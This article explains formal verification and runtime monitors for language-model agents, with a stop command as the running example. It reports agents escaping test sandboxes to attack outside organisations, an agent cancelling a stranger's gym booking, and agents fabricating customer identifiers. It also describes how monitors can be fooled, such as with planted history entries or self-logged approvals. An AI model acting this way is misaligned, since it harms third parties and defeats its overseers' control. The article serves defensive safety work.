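Developers of commercial language models rarely publish model sizes, but Gemma 2 27B, one of the models in the Planetarium tests, has about 27 billion parameters, nearly 200 times as many as VGG-16. The vision transformers are a better comparison because they also use attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the others. Gemma 2 27B is about 355,000 times as large as the biggest of these. The team that submitted the vision transformers had reduced them to two or three layers so that verifiers could analyze them,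 and the reduced models label only about 60% of images correctly.

The verifier would also have to cover many runs of the network. Unlike an image classifier, which runs once per image, a language model runs once for every token and reads its own earlier output each time. To prove something about a 500-token plan, the verifier would have to account for 500 runs and, at each run, every text the model might have written by then.

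Researchers have started trying to verify larger language models. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle begins "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". But faster tools alone probably won't close the gap soon.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier normally uses no information about how a network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the network's method from its parameters, in a form people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding makes proofs shorter.

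Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

The networks use a simple method. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the networks copy whatever they attend to. If the input is 12, 50, 31 and 7, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50.

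Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy. The obvious way is to run the network on all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences, which gives the exact accuracy but doesn't use the explanation.

A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The researchers proved that if a network of this type is right on all such simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. For 12, 50, 31, 7, the simplified versions include 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, for example by treating attention as depending only on the size of each number.

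| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is 25 points lower. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof uses less information about the network and relies on worst-case bounds for the rest.

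This makes the method useful for judging explanations. If an explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for more possible errors, which weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Unlike tests on samples, this method covers every possible input.

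The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors, because an explanation is only approximately right about each part of a network. If nobody knows how the errors interact, the proof has to cover the case where they all add up. For example, if 100 parts each contribute an error of 1 that is randomly positive or negative, the total is typically around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse with size, since a large language model has dozens of layers and theirs had one.

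One proposal is to replace worst-case assumptions with arguments about what is typical. Such arguments might work for larger networks, but the results would no longer be proofs.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so no one can tell from 95.3% accuracy which sequences the network might get wrong. This would be a poor guarantee for a stop command, because the errors could all occur with one phrasing of the command.

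Follow-up work seems to have focused on judging explanations of how networks work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any such explanation, because the test favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. It cites two further studies that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). No compact proof appears to exist yet for the kind of language model that agents use.

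### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train a network and then replace it with a simpler model, such as a decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, for example whether an obstacle is less than 40 centimetres away, and each sequence of results ends in an action. To check that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is close, a verifier only needs to look at each end point of the tree. A tree with 1,000 end points has 1,000 cases, whereas a network with 1,000 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

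Bastani and colleagues introduced the best-known method, VIPER, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *MAVIPER* (2022) explains that VIPER works in rounds. In each round, the current tree controls the robot for a while, and the software records what the trained network would have done in each situation. The software then adds these examples to its collection and trains a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

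VIPER gives more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm. The weight is the value of following the network from that situation minus the value of the worst available action. At the top of the stairs, these values might be 10 and −90, for a weight of 100. In an empty hall, they might be 10 and 9, for a weight of 1. So the tree learns to copy the network most closely near the stairs.

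Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. They also proved that a tree for a fuller version of Pong is robust to small changes in its inputs. In all three cases, the tree performed as well as the network it came from. But these are simple tasks with a few numerical inputs. On harder tasks, a tree may have to become very large or lose accuracy. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't have the best possible balance between size and performance.

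A tree that a program can verify may still be too complicated for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can look up the rules behind a single action in a VIPER tree but can't work through a deep tree themselves. The proof also applies only to the tree, so it doesn't cover the product if the manufacturer ships the original network because that network handles unusual situations better.

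The questions in a tree also need meaningful inputs, which in Pong are the positions of the ball and the paddle. Jeeves's tree could include the question "Has the owner asked me to stop?", but some part of the system has to work out the answer from what the owner said.

### Describing a stop request as an input region

For ACAS Xu, "another aircraft is close and approaching from the left" can be written as ranges of distance, angle and speed, but no such ranges describe a request to stop. The owner might say "stop", "that's enough" or "leave it", or just "Dad's asleep" while Jeeves is vacuuming outside his door. "Which bus stop is nearest?" contains the word "stop" but isn't a request to stop.

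A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, so a verifier could take the numbers for "stop" and prove that a property holds for every nearby point. But most of those points don't correspond to any word, and the point for "enough", which can mean the same thing, may be far away. The acceptable outputs are just as hard to describe. A cleaning robot could reply "Of course, stopping now" and keep vacuuming, so the specification has to cover the robot's subsequent actions as well as its reply.

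Researchers have partly solved this problem for images. One set of problems in the competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera pictures. Nobody can define "all pictures taken two metres left of the centre line" as ranges of pixel values, so researchers put a second network in front of it to generate pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The tools can then work with ranges of position and heading. Similarly, a designer could put a generator of stop requests in front of a language model. But the proof would cover only the pictures or requests that the generator can produce.

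The nearest existing work on language is safeNLP, also in the competition. It starts with sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and varies them by changing letters, changing words and having a language model rephrase them. Another network turns each version into a point described by 30 numbers. Each original sentence gets the smallest box that contains all its versions. The tools then try to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the correct label.

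The same could be done for "stop". The designers of safeNLP suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. In Jeeves, a filter could send stop requests straight to the power switch, so the size of the language model wouldn't matter. However, the proof starts from the 30 numbers and doesn't cover the network that produces them. A phrasing nobody anticipated may fall outside every box. A box might also contain the point for "don't stop yet", and the proof would then guarantee the wrong response.

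### Looking for the concept inside the network

Optimists can reply that people may not have to define a stop request themselves. A language model that responds sensibly to such requests probably represents them internally. If interpretability researchers could find that representation, a designer could specify that the robot stops whenever the internal signal for "the owner wants me to stop" is above a certain level. The signal is a set of numbers, so this condition defines a region that a verifier can use.

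The study by Gross and colleagues offers some support. In their networks, attention depended almost entirely on one internal pattern, which represented the size of a number and was about 620 times as strong as the next. Interpretability work had found the concept "larger", and some of their proofs used it. But the researchers could check that the pattern matched this concept because "larger" has an exact definition outside the network, which wanting the robot to stop does not have.

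The designer would therefore still need to show that the signal appears whenever the owner asks. Researchers can train detectors to find such signals, but they measure the detectors' accuracy on samples, so this evidence has the same limits as testing.

Even proving only that the signal always leads to stopping is far beyond current tools. If the signal appeared halfway through Gemma 2 27B, the remaining half would have more than 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the largest network in the competition.

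## Enforcing rules where the agent meets its tools

Even a language model too large to verify can affect the world only through its tools, the programs that send messages, move money or drive motors. Designers can put a runtime monitor between the model and these tools to check each action before it happens.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a visitor asks Jeeves to pay the plumber £80 from the owner's account. The owner has set the rule "no payment before identity is confirmed", and Jeeves can confirm it by sending a code to the owner's phone. If O *p* means that *p* held at some earlier step, the rule is:

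G(pay → O confirmed)

The language model proposes a tool call, a short structured text that names the payment tool, the plumber and the amount. The monitor then takes four steps:

1. Record: it intercepts the call and notes the tool and the inputs.
2. Translate: it turns these into true-or-false facts. "This is a payment" is true, and "this is a successful identity check" is false.
3. Update: it works out which state a small automaton would enter if the call went ahead.
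4. Decide: it allows the call, blocks it or replaces it.

| Current state | After a successful identity check | After a payment | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed (start) | Confirmed | Violated | Unconfirmed |
| Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

In the Unconfirmed state, a payment would lead to Violated, so the monitor blocks the call, leaves the automaton in Unconfirmed and returns an error message. If the language model then requests a code and the right one comes back, the automaton moves to Confirmed, and the monitor allows the next payment.

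The monitor can enforce this rule exactly, because the first unconfirmed payment already violates it. But the software must wait for the identity check to succeed before it moves to Confirmed, since counting the attempt alone would let a wrong code through. It also never leaves the Confirmed state, so if the owner enters a code in the morning, anyone can order payments for the rest of the day. Returning to Unconfirmed after each payment would fix this.

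These three states don't record whose identity the agent has confirmed, so a bank's agent could check one customer and pay from another's account. The rule needs variables for the customer and the account, so that it can require every payment to come after a confirmation of the account owner's identity. Some monitors pass such rules to a solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true.

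### Rules about single actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the agent is about to transfer money (the trigger) to someone outside the family (the condition), so the software asks the user to approve the transfer (the response). The software can also stop the task, carry out a preset action, or ask the language model to reconsider. The last option gives the weakest protection because it leaves the decision to the model.

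The conditions are ordinary program functions that can read the whole run so far. A programmer could therefore write a rule about earlier events, but would have to write the code to search for them. Most of the published examples concern only the next action.

One set of tests gave a simulated household robot dangerous tasks, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it over a laptop. A rule prevented this by allowing the robot to pour only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. Across ten categories of hazard, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without rules and none with them. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios where a car would otherwise have broken traffic rules or become stuck, enforcement let it pass every run.

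Wang and colleagues wrote the household rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results show that the software can enforce a suitable rule, but not how many hazards people would anticipate. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules and the researchers tried them on new cases, the rules caught 71% of the household hazards and 87% of the risky code. They also prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

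According to the published counts, AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that a code-writing agent tried to run, or 79%. The headline result, that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of the agent's unsafe executions, depends on excluding two categories. The researchers say the agent's code in those categories didn't contain the fault they had asked for.

### Rules about the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which is built to enforce rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. In a shop, for example, the agent may look up an order only after it has successfully used the customer's email address to find their ID, and that ID must belong to the owner of the order. This solves the bank's problem of confirming one person's identity and then serving another.

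Agent-C translates the rules into a formula, adds the trace so far and the proposed call, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. It discards the call if none could or if the solver gives no answer in time. Kamath and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound, meaning that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any tool call that Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records in the meantime and that Agent-C reads them correctly.

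This guarantee holds fully for rules about the past but is weaker for rules about the future. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C still lets the agent open a file, because the agent could close the file later. If the session ends with the file open, Agent-C can only report an error. A stop command without a deadline has the same weakness.

With open-weight models, whose parameters are public, Agent-C works during text generation. When a tool call fails the check, Agent-C rewinds to the point where the model chose the tool and generates an alternative. This requires probabilities that providers of commercial models don't reveal, so with GPT-5 or Claude it has to prompt the model again. Both methods give the same guarantee, but in a test with the small model Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, prompting again used 31% more input tokens than rewinding, and the agent completed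 36.5% of the tasks instead of 42.1%.

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle returns and flight bookings for simulated customers. They measured a safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly without breaking a rule.

| Agent and tasks | Runs that follow the rules, without and with Agent-C | Safe success rate, without and with Agent-C |
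|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% → 100% | 11.3% → 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% → 100% | 12.0% → 39.3% |

The researchers also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as details of a stranger's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none of them with it.

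In the abstract, Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figure matches an average over all tasks, including the forbidden ones. The success figures are harder to reproduce. Weighting the table's results by the number of tasks gives a smaller rise, from 61.0% to 64.3%.

The theorem predicts perfect conformance, so the interesting result is that success went up. This is probably in part because a run that breaks a rule already counts as a failure, and blocking the violation gives the agent another chance to succeed.

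Agent-C also did better than AgentSpec in most comparisons. With Qwen3-32B, the safe success rate on retail tasks was 53.3% for Agent-C and 37.4% for AgentSpec, although AgentSpec was slightly ahead on airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both tools, and AgentSpec's designers might have written better rules for it. The average task took 44% longer with Agent-C than with no monitor.

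### Verified policies and forecasts

A monitor is also a program and may contain mistakes, so *VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies its policy before the agent starts. A language model writes the policy as code, and once the code is verified, the software enforces it on each action. For the payment rule, a verifier could prove that the policy function never returns "allow" when the identity is unconfirmed. The proof would cover every possible payment, but the policy could still fail if someone stated the wrong property or the function received incorrect facts.

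All the monitors described so far intervene only when an action would break a rule. *ProbGuard* (2025) tries to intervene earlier by forecasting violations. It groups situations into a limited number of states and uses a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

Suppose Jeeves has the hob on. While it is in the kitchen, there is a 70% chance that it turns the hob off and a 30% chance that it walks out. Once it is out, there is a 50% chance that it comes back, a 30% chance that it turns the hob off remotely and a 20% chance that something catches fire. Let *a* be the chance of an eventual fire when Jeeves is in the kitchen and *b* the chance when it is out. Then *a* = 0.3*b* and *b* = 0.5*a* + 0.2, so *a* is about 7% and *b* about 24%. A monitor with a threshold of 20% would intervene as soon as Jeeves left the kitchen, even though leaving breaks no rule.

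The researchers report that ProbGuard improved safety and preserved task performance in tests with embodied agents and autonomous driving. But a forecast is an estimate and does not guarantee the outcome. It depends on probabilities that could change if the manufacturer replaced the language model or the owner bought a different cooker.

### The verifier tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found a much less encouraging result on τ-bench. They tested two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three arrangements, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the first, the language model called the tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and then checked its own proposal. The third added the company's rules to the checker's instructions. The agent could revise a rejected action up to three times in a turn. After that, the software let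 the last version through, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked runs.

| Agent and tasks | Completed: no checker, checker with rules | Completed safely: no checker, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

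The checker blocked 94.1% of the forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in retail, but the agent completed almost no retail tasks safely. Across all three arrangements, the safe success rate exceeded 5% only once, when it reached 5.3%.

A checker that blocks most unsafe actions can still leave many tasks unsafe, because a single missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the checker independently catches each with a probability of 94%, the chance that it catches all ten is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. Even then, the agent has to find a permitted way to finish the task. These agents usually failed even when nothing was blocked. They succeeded in 21.3% of checked runs with no rejections or tool errors, compared with 18.7% of runs with rejections but no tool errors. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising the conversation limit from 15 turns to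 30 improved the success rate by only two percentage points, and raising it to 80 added nothing more.

The main specific cause was that agents invented information. In one retail run without a checker, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted this, and the agent completed the task. GPT-OSS-20B made up names or identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs.

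The checker didn't stop this partly because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer, since the agent has to search before it can identify anyone. An agent could therefore search for an invented person and the checker would approve it. The 94.1% presumably leaves out most of these cases, since otherwise far fewer runs would have contained such a search. Sah and colleagues also describe the figure inconsistently, as a share of proposed actions in one place and a share of runs in another.

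The safe success rate was close to zero without a checker and rose slightly in most settings with one, although the phrase "verifier tax" suggests that enforcement lowered it. The checker did increase computing, because the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. It was a language model reading rules in English, so this was not a test of formal verification. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the checker with a program that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session.

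### Why Agent-C had the opposite result

Stronger language models explain only some of the difference. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, safely completed 42% of the retail tasks with Agent-C.

A more likely explanation is that the rules are precise. Under Agent-C, searching for John Doe doesn't help the agent, because the software compares the result with the owner of the order. The agent can make progress only by asking the customer, and it receives an error message stating that its call broke a rule.

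The studies also count violations differently. Sah and colleagues count a run as unsafe if the agent invents any identifier. The order rule in Agent-C allows a guess, as long as the agent finds the right customer before it opens the order. If the agent guesses wrongly and then asks the customer, the run could therefore be unsafe in one study and safe in the other. Sah and colleagues also simulated customers with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, while Kamath and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

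These differences make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the monitors. Finding out would require running both monitors with the same agents, customers and definition of a violation. Agent-C's results do show that enforcement need not ruin an agent's performance.

### Where the facts come from

All these checks depend on turning events into facts, and if those facts are false, the solver's verdict can be wrong even when its logic is correct. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that assesses finished runs and keeps this step separate from the logic. Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge reads the prices and dates from the booking records, uses a language model to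 determine any facts that aren't in structured fields, and passes the facts to a solver. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within the budget and rejects the dates.

Across three benchmarks, FormalJudge was on average 16.6% more accurate than language models that judged the whole run themselves. A 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. But Zhou and colleagues had no independent record of the right answers and used a majority vote of three leading language models instead, so the figures measure agreement with those models. Small error rates also add up. If a verdict needs ten facts and the language model gets each one right 98% of the time, all ten are right in only 82% of cases.

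Sometimes the record lacks the necessary facts. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two collections of attacks, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful call. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action such as deleting, paying or sending data out, and checked the runs against them with MonPoly, an existing monitor.

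The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%), which would be far too many for a monitor that blocks actions. In AgentDojo, only 52.4% of successful attacks set off a warning before the final harmful call. Two other monitoring programs, one of them formally verified, flagged exactly the same STAC chains, so the logic was probably not at fault.

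The problem was that an AgentDojo recording contains only one message from the user, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, which a list of keywords could do just as well. In recordings from τ-bench, by contrast, the customer gave permission before a change in 52.5% of the runs.

Kekatos and colleagues got better results from a rule that uses the agent's history and flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier data. In the banking tasks, the rule reduced false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

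However, attackers can tamper with the history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an entry for a known recipient, the monitor cleared 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade this rule. The researchers worked only with recordings, so they couldn't observe how an agent would react to a block.

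### How strong the evidence is

The review by Dantas and colleagues, which covers research up to the end of May 2026, indicates how little independent confirmation there is. They searched six databases, screened 71 records and included 38 studies. They rated certainty using GRADE, a system that medical researchers developed for judging a body of evidence. Seven of their nine main claims, each based on one or two studies in a narrow field, received the lowest grade, "very low", which means that new studies would probably produce substantially different figures.

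Dantas and colleagues judged six of the studies to have a low risk of bias and 14 a moderate risk, including AgentSpec and the verifier-tax study. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but say that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They also stress that nobody has replicated the verifier tax. They attribute the tax to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the checker never blocked the route most of the agents were already taking.

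These grades apply to measurements, such as how often agents finish their tasks. More trials don't make a soundness theorem like Agent-C's more certain, and its guarantee holds only if its assumptions do.

### What a monitor can enforce for corrigibility

Halting on command is the part of corrigibility that a monitor is best suited to enforce. The automaton needs two states, Running and Stopped. After a stop request, the monitor blocks every action except those on the short list of actions for finishing safely, and it cuts the power when the time limit expires. As with the small program that decides whether Jeeves starts a task, designers can prove that the monitor will do this whatever the language model outputs, even if training has given the model a reason to resist.

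The proof requires three things of the rest of the system. The stop request must reach the monitor without passing through the language model, for example from a physical button. The tools must not be able to change the monitor or disable the button. And every action must go through the monitor, which is hard to ensure when one of the tools runs scripts. A single approved call could start a script that sends a thousand messages, so the designers need further checks at the network connection and the motors.

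A monitor can also require approval for certain actions, or allow Jeeves to start helpers only from verified templates. The record of an approval has to come from the person. In the Agent-C experiments, an extra tool logged the customer's consent. If the language model can call such a tool itself, it can satisfy the rule without asking anyone. Kekatos and colleagues recommend tying each approval to an exact recipient and amount, so that permission to pay the plumber £80 can't authorise a payment of £800.

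A monitor observes only an agent's actions, so it cannot determine the agent's motives. Blocked attempts to resist shutdown are a useful warning sign, but this sign won't appear if the agent waits for a gap in the rules.

The monitor also can't detect most of the agent's influence on the owner, because detecting it requires comparing runs. It could check "I'm nearly finished" against the task list and block the message if two hours of work remain, but it would let through a selective remark that was true. Such remarks matter more when a rule requires the owner's approval for an action, because the agent can then take the action only by persuading the owner.

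## Joining the guarantees of separate layers into one for the whole agent

The proof that a monitor will halt Jeeves relies on guarantees about the rest of the robot, and those guarantees depend on further conditions. Computer scientists track such dependencies with assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a guarantee about one component that depends on stated assumptions about the others.

Contracts let engineers verify the components separately. If three components have 1,000 states each, a search of the whole system may have to cover a billion combinations. Three separate searches cover 3,000 states, plus the few needed to represent each component's assumptions.

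### A chain with a missing link

Suppose Jeeves has a perception component that listens to the owner, a planner that chooses movements, and a controller that drives the motors.

| Component | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The microphone works and can pick up the owner's voice | It reports every "stop" to the planner within 0.5 seconds |
| Planner | Perception reports every stop | After a stop, it never orders another movement |
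| Controller | The planner's halt message arrives | It halts the motors within 0.3 seconds of the message |

Even if a verifier proved all three contracts, Jeeves could still fail to obey its owner. Suppose the owner says "stop" while Jeeves is rolling down the hall. Perception reports the command, and the planner issues no more movement orders. But the controller halts only when it receives a halt message, which the planner's contract doesn't require it to send, so Jeeves keeps rolling even though every component has met its contract.

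Two contracts can be joined only if the promise of one logically implies the assumption of the next. A tool can check this, and here it would report the run in the hall as a counterexample. The engineers could add a promise to send a halt message to the planner's contract, but nothing yet guarantees that the message arrives, because the software that carries messages can crash too.

Reversing the default is safer. The planner could send a "go" message several times a second while movement is allowed, and the controller could halt the robot whenever the latest message is more than 0.5 seconds old. A lost message would then stop the robot. If the planner stops sending within 0.2 seconds of perception's report, the worst case is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.5 seconds, which meets the two-second limit. Late messages are still dangerous because the controller could treat an old permission as new,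 so each message needs a time stamp and the components' clocks must be synchronized.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the planner guarantees that it will order only safe speeds if the controller reports the robot's position correctly, and the controller guarantees correct positions if the speed is safe, because the robot's wheels slip at high speed. If both go wrong at the same moment, neither has broken its contract. Engineers avoid this by requiring each component to behave correctly at the next step if the other has done so at every step up to now, so that neither can be the first to fail.

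Missing assumptions have caused real incidents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models were told they were in a simulation without Internet access. The instructions didn't limit where the agents could search, which was safe only if the machines were offline. A configuration error had left them online, and the agents broke into three organisations. In another case, an Australian asked his agent whether it could move him up a gym's waiting list. The gym's booking software didn't check whether a caller was allowed to cancel someone else's reservation, perhaps because its ordinary screens never offered that option. The agent called the software directly and removed the person at the front of the queue.

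### A proposal for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that every safe language-model agent needs at least three layers joined by contracts. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

| Layer | When it checks | What it assumes | What it guarantees, with some probability |
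|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms, handles the water correctly and breaks no rule |
| Operational | After reading the sensors, and again during the task | The user layer's guarantee holds | The robot acts only in conditions for which it is certified |
| Functional | Continuously during movement | Conditions are as certified, and the speed is within its limit | The robot hits nobody and never pushes too hard |

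The user layer would reject a plan that left out the water. The operational layer would block the visit to Room 15 if a clinical procedure was under way there, and the functional layer would make the robot wait if a resident stepped into the corridor. Lower layers also report problems upwards, so if someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the upper layers can revise the plan.

Bensalem and colleagues derive the layers from the information the robot has at each time. Before it starts, it has the request but no information about whether Room 15 is closed. Its sensors later show whether the room is closed, but not who will step into the corridor a minute later. Because information arrives over time, there is good reason to check more than once. This also explains why a tool like Agent-C, which enforces rules about tool calls, can't prevent a collision.

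The claim that three layers are strictly necessary is weaker than it sounds, because Bensalem and colleagues count even a single program that makes the three checks at different times as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. It is hard to imagine a counterexample under that definition. An agent that only sends emails also has little use for a layer that prevents collisions. None of the three contracts guarantees that the robot will halt when a person tells it to, so a designer would have to add that guarantee.

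### Calculating the combined guarantee

To illustrate the arithmetic, Bensalem and colleagues assume that the user layer's guarantee holds with probability 0.95, the operational layer's with 0.90, and the functional layer's with 0.92. The robot is safe only if all three hold. If nothing else is known, the worst case is that the failures never overlap, and the probability of safety is at least:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 0.77

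If two layers sometimes fail on the same run, the sum of the failure probabilities counts that run twice, so the true probability that no layer fails is higher than 0.77. Suppose each pair fails together 2% of the time and all three fail together 0.4% of the time. The exact probability is then 0.77 + 3 × 0.02 − 0.004 = 0.826. Leaving out the last term gives 0.83, which is an upper bound because the omitted term is subtracted. The paper also gives this version but wrongly presents it as a lower bound.

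The paper's preferred formula multiplies conditional probabilities. The operational layer's 0.90 becomes 0.94 when it counts only runs in which the user layer's guarantee held, and the functional layer's 0.92 becomes 0.96 when both earlier guarantees held:

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Both formulas are supposed to be exact, so 0.826 and 0.857 can't both be right for the same robot. The figure of 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, but the other calculation uses an assumed rate of 2%.

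Bensalem and colleagues say that the numbers are illustrative and don't certify a real robot. Some of the numbers also come from measurements of a different quantity. For example, the 0.95 rests partly on AgentSpec's success at stopping dangerous household tasks, but the contract needs the probability that a plan breaks no rule, which also depends on how often the language model proposes something dangerous. Even with a 0.857 chance of success per round, a robot would have only a 21% chance of completing ten independent rounds of visits without a failure.

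The same problem arises even with much better layers when tasks are longer. Suppose each of three layers meets its guarantee with probability 0.99 at every step, independently of the other layers and of earlier steps. The chance of no failure in 100 steps is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For that chance to reach 99%, each layer could fail only about once in 30,000 steps. Showing this by testing would take about 90,000 trials per layer without a failure, by the rule of 3/*n* used earlier for the stop command.

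### One language model in every layer

The calculation assumed that the layers fail independently, which is unlikely if the same language model runs every layer, as it could in an ACE agent. If the model misinterprets a phrase in layer 2, it will probably misinterpret it in layer 5 too. Whether this makes the agent safer or less safe depends on how the layers work together.

When every layer has to hold, shared failures raise the chance that the whole agent succeeds. If all three layers always failed at the same steps, the chance of 100 clean steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% instead of 5%. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call the effect on their bounds pessimistic. The guarantee remains valid but may be too weak to certify a robot that is safe enough.

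Shared failures do much more harm when one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as ACE's top layer is meant to do for the layers below it. If three independent checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions, all three will miss the same action only once in a million. If they are copies of one language model with the same blind spot, all three will miss one in a hundred, so a designer who assumed independence could underestimate the rate of missed actions by a factor of 10,000.

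An incident at OpenAI in July shows how mistakes can also spread between copies of a model. Agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lu and Bengio report that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and roughly 700 took part. One of them recognised that the attack was outside its intended task, then reasoned, "Peers doing it. We should continue." These were separate agents, so the incident doesn't measure how often the layers of one agent would fail together. But an ACE layer reads the other layers' reasoning and could accept a bad reason in the same way.

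Bensalem and colleagues suggest controlling the robot's movements with a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but this probably helps less, because the models share much of their training text and every layer works from the same plan.

### Problems the proposal leaves open

Nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities in these contracts reliably. Standard statistical methods assume independent samples, but each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, and the same instruction can lead to different plans. Even a small error affects the combined figure, which would fall from 0.857 to about 0.82 if the true conditional probability for the operational layer were 0.90 instead of 0.94. The uncertainty also grows with every layer, and the developers have to measure all the probabilities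 again when they replace the language model.

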